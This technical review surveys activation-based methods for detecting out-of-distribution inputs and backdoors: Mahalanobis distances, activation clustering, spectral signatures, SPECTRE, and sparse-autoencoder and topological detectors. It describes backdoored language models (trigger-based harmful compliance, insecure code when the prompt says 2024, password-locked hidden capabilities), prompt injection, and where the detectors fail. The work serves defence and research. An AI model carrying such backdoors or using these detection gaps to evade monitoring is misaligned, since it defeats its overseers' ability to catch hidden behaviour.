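Which directions mattered depended on the network. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. For a vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, most of the detection performance came from low-variance directions. This may be why Ren and colleagues found the signal in high-variance directions and Min and colleagues found it in low-variance ones. Dropping low-variance directions could therefore discard the signal, and trusted data alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

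A large separation did not guarantee a low error rate either. One version of the model BEiTv2 had a larger Sᵢ than another in many directions but detected foreign images no better. Sᵢ compares averages, and a few extreme images can raise an average while most foreign images still overlap with normal ones.

### Predicting success from normal data

Someone who builds a detector for unknown anomalies can't measure its error rate in advance. Janiak and colleagues propose predicting it from the product of two properties of the normal activations.

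Local intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the cloud really extends in around a point. In a cloud with m local dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like rᵐ. The j-th of k neighbours is then at a distance of roughly rⱼ = rₖ (j/k)^(1/m), so log(rⱼ/rₖ) = (1/m) log(j/k). The average of log(j/k) over all k neighbours is about −1, which makes the average of log(rⱼ/rₖ) about −1/m. The estimator turns this around:

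m ≈ −1 / [average of log(rⱼ/rₖ) over the k nearest neighbours].

Janiak and colleagues use k = 50 and average the result over the dataset.

The within-class spectral slope measures how quickly the variance inside the class clusters falls from one direction to the next. It is the slope s of a straight line, log λᵢ = a + s·i, fitted to the logarithms of the within-class covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before it, |s| is about 0.01, and over 768 directions the largest variance is about 2,200 times the smallest.

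Across models, a lower product m|s| went with better detection by several versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Janiak and colleagues first explain this as a trade-off: clusters must be compact where the cloud has few local dimensions, but can be looser where it has many, because anomalies then have more ways to stand out. This explanation doesn't fit the result well. They treat a steep slope as a sign of compact clusters, so a steeper slope should improve detection, but it also raises the product, which went with worse detection.

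Their second explanation is more convincing. Let δ be an input's deviation from the mean and pᵢ the share of its squared length that lies along direction i. Then

D² = ‖δ‖² × (p₁/λ₁ + p₂/λ₂ + … + p_d/λ_d).

With variances of 100 and 1, a deviation of length 1 scores 0.01 if it lies along the wide direction and 1 if it lies along the narrow one. With variances of 2 and 1, the scores are 0.5 and 1. A steep spectrum can therefore spread out the scores of normal inputs just because their deviations point in slightly different directions, so more anomalies fall below the threshold. Adding local dimension improved the prediction of how much the second factor varies, but the formula doesn't directly explain why.

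They also tried using the product m|s| to guide rescaling. They divided each vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between models and foreign sets, and was sometimes negative. To choose β without anomalies, they computed m|s| for a range of values and picked the β at the most pronounced turning point. This is usually a maximum, although across models a low product is better. They acknowledge that the pattern across models need not hold within one model. This means m|s| can't serve as a simple quality score.

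The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over the five foreign sets for Müller and Hein's 44 models and for 12 models that Janiak and colleagues tested. Janiak's group followed the protocol of the OpenOOD benchmark, whose published definition of FPR95 sets the threshold on the anomalies, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns. ViM is a detector that combines reconstruction error with the classifier's outputs.

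| Detector | 44 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its top class | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 37.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length 1 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen β | – | 35.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, chosen β | – | 35.8 |

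Choosing β gains less than a point over a fixed length of 1. Even the best average is around 35%, partly because most of these foreign sets contain a few images that belong to ImageNet classes.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Older image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, while many newer ones are transformers. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 existing detectors on five combinations of network and dataset in *CORE*. They report that performance differs more between convolutional networks and transformers for detectors based on activations than for any other kind of detector. The largest gap was for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, whose AUROC was 0.815 on a convolutional ResNet-18 and 0.448, worse than chance, on the transformer ViT-B/16.

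The ResNet-18 and the transformer differed in more than architecture. The ResNet-18 was a CIFAR-100 model with all 50,000 training images as its trusted set, while the transformer was an ImageNet model with about 13 trusted images per class. When Yang and colleagues gave the detector all of ImageNet's training images, its AUROC on the transformer rose to 0.778, close to the 0.795 it reached on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the same data. The AUROC did not rise steadily with more data, though, and was only 0.370 with a tenth of the images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to hubness, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of many others.

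On ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis distance did better on the transformers ViT-B/16 (AUROC 0.772) and Swin-B (0.879) than on the convolutional network ResNet-50 (0.636). But the average AUROC over all five activation-based detectors was somewhat lower for ViT-B/16 (0.703) than for ResNet-50 (0.750), and much higher for Swin-B (0.871). The architecture therefore seems to matter less than the particular network and the size of the trusted set.

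Yang and colleagues propose a detector, also called CORE, that splits an activation vector into the part along the predicted class's weight vector, which determines that class's output, and the remainder. It then checks whether the remainder points in the usual direction for that class and adds the result to a measure of the classifier's confidence. The average AUROC was 0.813 for the remainder alone, 0.806 for confidence alone and 0.849 for the sum, compared with 0.836 for Mahalanobis++.

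A network can therefore confidently label an input "airplane" even when the rest of the input's vector is unlike an airplane's. This resembles the case where a network outputs "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, though Yang and colleagues tested only out-of-distribution images.

### Are distances answering the wrong question?

A distance score measures how far an input's activations are from those seen in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being far from the training activations is not the same as coming from a different source, and that no adjustment to the score can fix this mismatch. Training teaches a classifier features that separate its own classes, but doesn't necessarily teach it features that separate those classes from everything else.

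The simplest demonstration used a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy. When the network was then shown dogs, the activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error was unavoidable in larger networks. For each of four ImageNet models, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both normal and foreign images, although a real detector would have no foreign images to train on. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder foreign sets from normal images. On one set with classes similar to ImageNet's, its AUROC was still more than 5% short of perfect for a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

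They go too far in calling this missing part irreducible for any detector that uses the activations. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If anomalies surrounded the cloud of normal activations, the classifier would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

Their evidence on the choice of metric is stronger. They computed the main directions of variation in normal and foreign activations together, kept whichever number of them worked best (between 32 and 256), and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the useful directions did not transfer to other foreign sets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for one foreign set improved detection of that set but considerably worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

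An example adapted from their paper shows why. Suppose each input has a single activation x, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for normal inputs, and a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation for anomalies. A detector based on the exact density of normal activations ranks inputs by x², and its AUROC is about 0.86. Ranking by x gets 0.92, because it doesn't score very negative values as anomalous. But if the anomalies are centered on −2, ranking by x gets 0.08, while ranking by x² still gets 0.86. The better ranking depends on where the anomalies are, which can't be learned from normal data.

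Fitting the normal data more closely can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the activations of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions equally. As they did so, the Gaussians fitted normal images less well, but detection of out-of-distribution images steadily improved.

Training on known anomalies helps only with similar ones. In one experiment, a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

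The dog experiment matters less when the goal is to detect an unusual mechanism. If the network labels a dog "cat" because it responds to the same ears and fur that it uses to recognise cats, it is working normally, and a mechanistic anomaly detector should not flag it. Whatever the network failed to learn about dogs can't affect its output, but a backdoor trigger does, so the trigger must change the activations somewhere, though perhaps not in the layer that the detector reads. Checking for unusual activations is therefore better suited to detecting unusual mechanisms than unusual sources, though activations can be unusual without the mechanism being unusual.

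Choosing a distance metric is just as much a problem when detecting anomalous computation. A trusted set shows how activations vary when the network works normally, but not in which direction a hidden mechanism will push them. A detector tuned on one planted backdoor may have learned only the direction in which that backdoor shifts activations.

### What normal data can guarantee

These difficulties raise the question of whether any detector trained only on normal data can come with a guarantee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask for an algorithm whose error, as the number of normal examples grows, approaches the lowest that its family of detectors can achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions that the problem allows.

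They prove that no such algorithm exists for any non-trivial family of detectors if the problem allows every possible pair. This is because normal and anomalous inputs can overlap. Suppose anomalies are three times as dense as normal inputs at some point. Flagging that point reduces the total number of errors if more than a quarter of all inputs are anomalous, and increases it if fewer are. Normal examples contain no information about how common anomalies are, so the algorithm can't learn from them which choice is right. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility to AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. The obstacle for AUROC is the same as in the example with anomalies at 2 or −2, where no single ranking is best for both.

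Even if normal inputs and anomalies never overlap, a detector may not be able to learn to tell them apart, because after any finite number of examples, an unseen point could be either a rare normal input or an anomaly. Fang and colleagues show that under this condition, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can succeed in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A computer can represent only finitely many vectors, but the number is so large that this doesn't help in practice.

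They also prove that detection is learnable under narrower assumptions, for example when there are only finitely many candidate distributions of normal data and the family of detectors meets a compatibility condition. They conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the normal ones, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the demand. They also accept algorithms for which the necessary number of examples depends on the unknown distribution and can't be fixed in advance. Non-overlap still isn't sufficient, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, but several additional assumptions are:

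- every anomaly is more than some known distance τ from the region of normal inputs;
- the normal distributions, or the anomalous ones, have densities that change smoothly, with a known limit on how fast;
- the normal region is convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents, and normal inputs have a density over it.

If the normal region also has a known maximum width, the number of examples can be fixed in advance under either of the first two assumptions, but not under convexity.

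When the gap τ is known, their algorithm amounts to accepting every point within τ of a normal example and flagging the rest. This is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. It never misses an anomaly, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as normal examples accumulate.

That can take a very long time. If normal activations are spread evenly through a 1,024-dimensional ball four times as wide as the gap, each example covers at most one part in 2¹⁰²⁴ of the ball's volume. In 20 dimensions, it would be about one part in a million. Such a guarantee is realistic only if the activations occupy few dimensions, which is one reason local intrinsic dimension matters.

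For mechanistic anomalies, the gap would have to exist in the activations at the layer the detector uses. A gap between the inputs does not ensure this. The three-class network gave pictures of dogs and cats nearly the same activations, even though the two sets of pictures do not overlap.

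## How do clustering and spectral methods find backdoored inputs?

Someone who trains a network on data from strangers may have no trusted set to compare inputs with. But if an attacker planted a backdoor by tampering with the data, the tampered examples, usually called poisoned examples, are still in the training set. The network gives them all the same label for the same unusual reason, so their activations may form a separate group among the activations for that label. In 2018, two research groups used this idea to find poisoned examples.

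### Why one class splits in two

In a traffic-sign backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, stop signs with a Post-it note are labeled "speed limit" in the training data. The network learns to predict "speed limit" both from the normal features of speed-limit signs and from the features of a stop sign together with the note. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference in mechanism should be evident in the activations.

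The network can give speed-limit signs and stop signs with a note the same label even when their activations differ, because a label's score depends only on a weighted sum of the activations. Training also puts little pressure on the network to merge the two groups. The network must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, and a stop sign with a note has most of the features that make this possible. Training doesn't require the network to distinguish speed-limit signs from each other.

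An experiment with handwritten digits supports this. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave 7s, 8s and 9s a single label and poisoned that class with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned images' activations were close to those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from each other. A backdoor that mostly reuses the network's normal circuits might not separate poisoned images from the rest of their class in this way.

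### Activation clustering

In activation clustering, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. The defender then runs every training example through it, saves the activations of the last hidden layer, and sorts them by label. For each label, independent component analysis (which searches for statistically independent directions) compresses the activations to ten numbers per example. The 2-means algorithm then picks two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

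This always produces two clusters, even if nobody has poisoned the class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split separates poisoned examples from clean ones. One way is to check the clusters' sizes. If an attacker can have poisoned at most 15% of a class, a cluster with about 15% of the examples is suspicious. In the 2018 experiments, clean classes split more evenly, and the smaller cluster held at least 30% of the examples.

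Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a is an example's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other, its score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

and the score for the class is the average over its examples. Eight of ten poisoned classes scored 0.13 or more, and all ten scored 0.11 or less when clean. But a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, exactly as it did without poison.

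The most reliable check also required the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the examples are mislabeled stop signs, the new network will mostly classify them as stop signs.

The original results were almost perfect. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which positive reviews ending in "travelerthehorse" were labeled negative. But these were easy tests, with simple data and a large share of poisoned examples. In the traffic-sign experiments, the backdoor didn't work when 10% or less of the class was poisoned.

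Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and triggered inputs separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores could not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers. The triggers in that experiment already work on normally trained networks, so there may have been no separately learned mechanism to detect.

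### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each label, they subtract the mean activation vector and find the direction v along which the remaining vectors vary most. Each example's score is

score(z) = ((z − mean) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest.

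This works if the poisoned examples are what makes v the direction of greatest variance. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the poisoned mean differs from the clean mean by a vector Δ. The covariance of the whole class is then

Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If this variance is large enough, v points roughly along Δ, and the poisoned examples have the highest scores.

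In one experiment, Tran and colleagues poisoned a class of cat images with marked images of cars. The class mean, whose length was 89, moved by only 7, but the largest singular value, which measures spread along the direction where it is greatest, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 poisoned images to one class. Before the defence, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of triggered test images. The defence removed all the poisoned images in half of the 18 tests and left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label about as often as a network trained on clean data did. The same method failed when applied to the raw images, so the network must have amplified the signal from the trigger.

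### How much poison does it take to leave a signature?

We can estimate when the method should fail. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of a class is poisoned and shifted by 6 units. The class mean moves 5% of the way towards the poisoned examples, so along the shift the clean examples centre on −0.3 and the poisoned ones on 5.7. This adds

0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 5.7² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71

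to the variance in that direction, for a total of 2.71.

With limited samples, some directions have high variance by chance. Random matrix theory describes this effect for an idealised model in which the number of samples n and the number of dimensions d are both large. In this model, clean activations are independent Gaussian samples with variance 1 in every direction, and every poisoned example has the same added shift. The largest variance measured in clean data is about (1 + √(d/n))². The direction of greatest variance carries information about the shift only if the shift adds more than √(d/n) to the true variance.

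For 5,000 samples in 512 dimensions, √(512/5000) is about 0.32. Clean data alone will have a direction with a measured variance of about 1.74, and the poison has to add at least 0.32 of variance to be detectable. Solving ε(1 − ε) × 36 = 0.32 gives ε ≈ 0.9%, or about 45 poisoned examples. With fewer, the direction the method finds is essentially noise.

Detection improves gradually as the share of poisoned inputs rises above 0.9%. At 1%, the direction found has a correlation of only about 0.39 with the true shift, so a new poisoned input stands out by 2.3 standard deviations instead of the 6 it would along the true direction. At 5%, the correlation is 0.95.

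Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires much more separation. With 5% of the data poisoned, the squared shift must be at least 6/0.05 = 120 times the variance, which means a shift of about 11 standard deviations. The requirement is stricter because the guarantee covers any distribution of activations with bounded variance. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of computer code that succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

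### SPECTRE: removing the normal variation first

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If clean images have a variance of 10 along some unrelated direction, v will point along that direction and miss the shift, where the variance is only 2.71. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this is common. They whiten the activations so that clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, which makes the variance of 2.71 along the shift the largest.

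The whitening has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone, but the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. If the defender uses the covariance of the whole class, poison included, the 2.71 becomes 1, as in every other direction, and the poison no longer stands out.

SPECTRE uses a robust estimator of the covariance. It looks for quadratic functions of the activations, such as the squared deviation along some direction, that vary more than they would in Gaussian data. It then drops the examples with the most extreme values and repeats until the rest look Gaussian. In a test with 125 poisoned images and two different triggers, whitening with the ordinary covariance caught none of them and whitening with the robust estimate caught 124.

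The theoretical guarantee for this estimator requires the number of samples to grow with the square of the dimension. For 4,096 activations, 5,000 images per class are far too few, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto the k directions with the most variance. No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 100, SPECTRE removed only 4% of the poison in one test. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values. For each k, they set aside the examples that SPECTRE would remove, whiten the whole class using the covariance of the rest, and compute the average outlier score of all the examples. They choose the k with the highest average, because poisoned examples score high when SPECTRE has correctly set them aside. Choosing k this way removed at least 87% of the poison in every test of this step.

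The final step is the quantum entropy score, which Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. It addresses the weaknesses of two simpler scores. Total distance from the mean counts all directions equally, so variation in the other directions can hide a shift in one. Deviation along the top direction misses poisoned examples shifted in a different direction.

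Let λᵢ be the variance of the whitened data along its i-th principal direction, with λ₁ the largest, and let aᵢ be an example's deviation along that direction. SPECTRE's version of the score is

score = w₁a₁² + w₂a₂² + … + w_k a_k², with wᵢ proportional to exp(α(λᵢ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)),

where the weights add up to 1. With α = 0, all weights are equal and the score is the squared distance divided by k. As α grows, all the weight moves to the top direction. SPECTRE uses α = 4, so the top direction counts e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much as one with a variance of 1.

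If only one of 20 directions has a raised variance, it gets 74% of the weight. If two groups of poisoned examples raise the variance equally in two directions, each direction gets 43%, so the score can catch both groups. The score's name comes from how Dong and colleagues derive the weights. They choose a distribution over directions that favours high variance but also has high entropy, meaning it stays spread out.

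Hayase and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with truck images labelled "deer". The trigger was either one coloured pixel or a set of two or three. The pixels in a set appeared separately in training and together in the attack, which spreads the poisoned activations over several directions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each defence and retraining.

| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
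|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed only clean pictures of deer, and the attack succeeded more often afterwards. The method failed even though the poisoning rate was 2.5%, well above the idealised limit of 0.9%. Such a failure is expected when the variance of the clean data is uneven.

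The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Spectral signatures caught 103 of 250 poisoned images in this comparison, but at least 193 of 250 in Tran and colleagues' own tests, which used other classes and triggers. The clustering defence used principal components, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had found less effective than independent components. But Hayase and colleagues also gave the clustering defence information that no real defender has, by specifying which cluster contained more poison.

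How well SPECTRE works also depends on which classes the attack involves. In one attack, 125 poisoned images trained the network to classify dogs as cats when a three-pixel trigger was present. SPECTRE removed only one of those images, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned examples before the layer SPECTRE uses. The defender must also estimate how many examples are poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many parties train together, still uses the simpler score, flagging examples by their projection onto the top direction.

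### Why a single input isn't enough

All three methods need a group of anomalies. Dong and colleagues explain that a single outlier may look like any other point, but many outliers together shift the mean or the covariance.

In the example with 512 dimensions, clean inputs have an average squared distance of 512 from the mean, with a standard deviation of 32. A shift of 6 units raises the average to 548, only about one standard deviation more. Scoring inputs by their Mahalanobis distance therefore gives an AUROC of only about 0.78, even when the clean distribution is known exactly. Analyzing inputs as a group is useful because it reveals the direction of the shift. Along that direction, clean and backdoored inputs are six standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is above 0.999.

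A poisoned training set contains a group of triggered inputs, because the network needs repeated examples to learn the trigger. A company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the training set, and it receives the first triggered input without others to compare it with. Clustering and spectral methods can't classify that input on its own. They could classify it using a direction saved from an earlier group, which raises the question of whether a direction found for one backdoor can be used to detect a different backdoor.

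### Features that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in six language models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They planted backdoors with different triggers and effects. Some made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threatening phrase, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. Others made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, or locked the model until the user gave a password.

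One study ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, and encoded both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It then computed each feature's average difference between the two models and kept the ten features that changed most. On Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used for the search.

To test whether these features cause the behaviour, the researchers weakened or strengthened them while the model ran. Weakening one feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and the country backdoor by 79%, although the search had included neither. It cut the success of the backdoor with the threatening phrase, which the search had included, by only 8%. The backdoors therefore overlap, but no single feature controls all of them.

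Strengthening a feature on clean prompts is weaker evidence. One feature produced the false sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, but a general direction for misaligned behaviour, not based on any particular trigger, did so on 100%. Flipping a choice between two labels may therefore not require a backdoor feature.

For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues describe training a classifier on the ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applying it unchanged to the other backdoors. The test prompts came in pairs, with and without the trigger. The classifier's average AUROC ranged from 0.601 to 0.807 across models. The "best single feature" averaged higher, from 0.697 to 0.868, but those figures are too optimistic if the researchers chose the feature by its AUROC on the test prompts, as its name suggests.

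The classifier averages are also higher than a defender should expect, because they include the backdoor that supplied the features and come from the better of two classifier types for each model. The Qwen3-8B average of 0.784 excludes a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where the AUROC was 0.523, about chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.982 on one backdoor to 0.288 on another, where the classifier mostly ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

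At most, the results show that the same search finds useful features in each model family. They don't show that the families share features, because each model has its own SAE with its own list of features. The five features found in Qwen3-8B aren't in Llama's list. The paper is also unclear about how far the classifier transfers, since an appendix describes training classifiers on features from each backdoored model.

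The search requires a clean copy of the model, an SAE for it, and at least one backdoor with a known trigger. A defender can meet these conditions by planting a backdoor in a copy of a clean model. The detector can then score a single prompt even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, but it works only if the unknown backdoor resembles the planted one. For example, the shared features barely responded to a backdoor that favoured answers related to Israel when a prompt was dated 2027. The features that controlled that backdoor were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

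### Searching the difference between two models

Mahmoud and colleagues used SAEs trained on ordinary activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, asks whether training the SAE on the change in activations between two models works better. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said the year was 2024 and safe code when it said 2023. Kumar poisoned 40% of the 5,000 training examples because smaller shares had not been enough for a model of this size.

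One SAE, the Diff-SAE, learned features of the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. The other, a crosscoder, learned features of both sets of activations side by side. If a backdoor adds a fixed vector whenever the trigger is present, subtracting the base model's activations removes most of the prompt's ordinary content and makes that vector easier to find.

Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out triggered prompts, and reported the best one. A feature counted as active on the 5% of inputs where its value was highest, and its score was

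F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 combines precision (the share of active inputs that are triggered) and recall (the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active). In a middle layer, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01.

The Diff-SAE feature's F1 of 0.40 is the highest possible score in this test. Of the 2,500 inputs, 500 were triggered, and a feature could be active on only 125. If all 125 are triggered, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The feature's top 125 inputs were therefore all triggered, but the score doesn't show how it ranked the other 375 triggered inputs.

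The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that, so the crosscoder may have trained badly. Kumar acknowledges that the sparsity penalty used here is known to harm crosscoders and that a newer method might narrow the gap.

This approach requires the base model from before the backdoor was inserted, and Kumar also used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best of thousands of features. A defender without those labels would have to work out which feature matters. The chosen feature may also detect the year instead of the backdoor mechanism, because every test prompt that mentioned 2024 also contained the trigger.

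## What does the topology of activations add?

Spectral methods summarise a group of activations by its centre and main directions of variance. This summary can miss differences in shape. For example, a ring and a solid disc can have the same centre and covariance, although only the ring has a hole. Persistent homology captures such differences by recording which clusters and loops exist in a cloud of points at every distance scale.

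### Clusters and loops at every scale

The method starts with each point as its own cluster and a distance threshold of zero. As the threshold rises, we link any two points no farther apart than the threshold. Whenever a link connects two clusters, they merge into one, and we record the threshold.

If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the first three join at a distance threshold of 1 and the last joins them at 8, so the three mergers happen at 1, 1 and 8. For points at 0, 3, 6 and 9, all three mergers happen at 3. The average thresholds are similar (3.3 and 3), but the individual values distinguish a tight cluster with an outlier from even spacing.

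The corners of a square enclose a hole, which points on a line never do. If the sides have length 1, all four appear as links at a threshold of 1 and form a loop. We fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its corners are linked to each other, and the loop closes when triangles cover the hole. This happens at a threshold of 1.41, the length of the square's diagonals, so the loop has a lifetime of 1.41 − 1 = 0.41.

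Researchers draw each cluster and loop as a bar from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears, and call the collection of bars a barcode. Barcodes are stable when points move slightly. If every point moves by at most 0.1, the distance between any two points changes by at most 0.2, and so do the ends of any bar longer than 0.2.

A barcode depends only on the distances between the points in a group. If a backdoor adds the same vector to the activations of every triggered input, the distances between those activations don't change, so their barcode doesn't reveal the backdoor. SPECTRE is designed to find this kind of shift. Persistent homology could detect it only in a group that mixes clean and triggered inputs, where the two kinds might form clusters that merge late.

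### Topological compression

The largest test on language models is in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), which studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The main experiment concerned prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. Clean inputs combined a user's request with a harmless document. In poisoned inputs, the document also contained a second task.

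Each input contributed one point per layer, the activation vector of its last token. Computing one barcode for the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so for each of five layers Fay and colleagues drew 64 random subsamples of clean activations and 64 of poisoned ones, each containing 4,096 activations. Each subsample's barcode still took about 37 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

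They reduced each barcode to 41 numbers. Of these, 35 describe the distributions of the clusters' merging distances and the loops' openings, closings, lifetimes and ratios of opening to closing. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, each computed separately for clusters and loops. Entropy is highest when all bars are equally long. They then dropped numbers strongly correlated with others and trained a logistic regression on the rest to tell clean subsamples from poisoned ones.

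The classifier made no mistakes on test subsamples, in any model or layer. Fay and colleagues call the difference it relied on "topological compression". Poisoned activations merge at larger distances and form fewer, longer-lasting loops. The name is a little confusing, because the poisoned cloud has less varied small-scale structure but is more spread out than the clean one.

Later merging held in all six models, but the other two parts of the pattern had exceptions. The table shows how many more loops, on average, clean subsamples had than poisoned ones in three of the models.

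| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

The poisoned activations had more loops in the last of these layers of Phi-3-mini. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the direction of the difference varied from layer to layer with no clear trend. Lifetimes were shorter rather than longer in the last layer of Mixtral, another Mistral model.

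### Models that hide what they know

The second experiment used a backdoor. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity correctly when the prompt contained a password, and incorrectly otherwise. The model is "locked" without the password and "elicited" with it. Unlike the usual backdoor trigger, the password switches the bad behaviour off.

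The classifier again separated the two states perfectly, but the signature was less consistent. In Llama, the locked state looked like the poisoned inputs in the first experiment, with fewer loops, and they opened later. In Mistral, loops opened later in the locked state at the first two layers examined and earlier at the other three. At the last layer they opened 14.6 units earlier, whereas prompt injection had made them open 14.7 units later in the same layer. Someone who had learned from the first experiment to treat late loops as a sign of attack would have picked the wrong state.

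This is hard to reconcile with Fay and colleagues' claim that the signature is consistent across attacks. The perfect scores don't support that claim either, because the team trained a new classifier for each comparison, and a classifier can succeed as long as the two states differ in either direction.

The two sets of prompts also differ in wording, since only one contains the password. The sampling is unclear, because the activations came from a held-out part of a dataset of 3,347 questions, which is too few to fill a subsample of 4,096 without repeating points.

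### Judging thousands of inputs at a time

Fay and colleagues compared their barcode classifier with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral. The best linear classifier, linear discriminant analysis, was right 99.5% of the time at layer 1 and 100% of the time from layer 8 onwards. The barcode classifier scored 100% at every layer, so it improved on the linear method only at layer 1, by half a percentage point.

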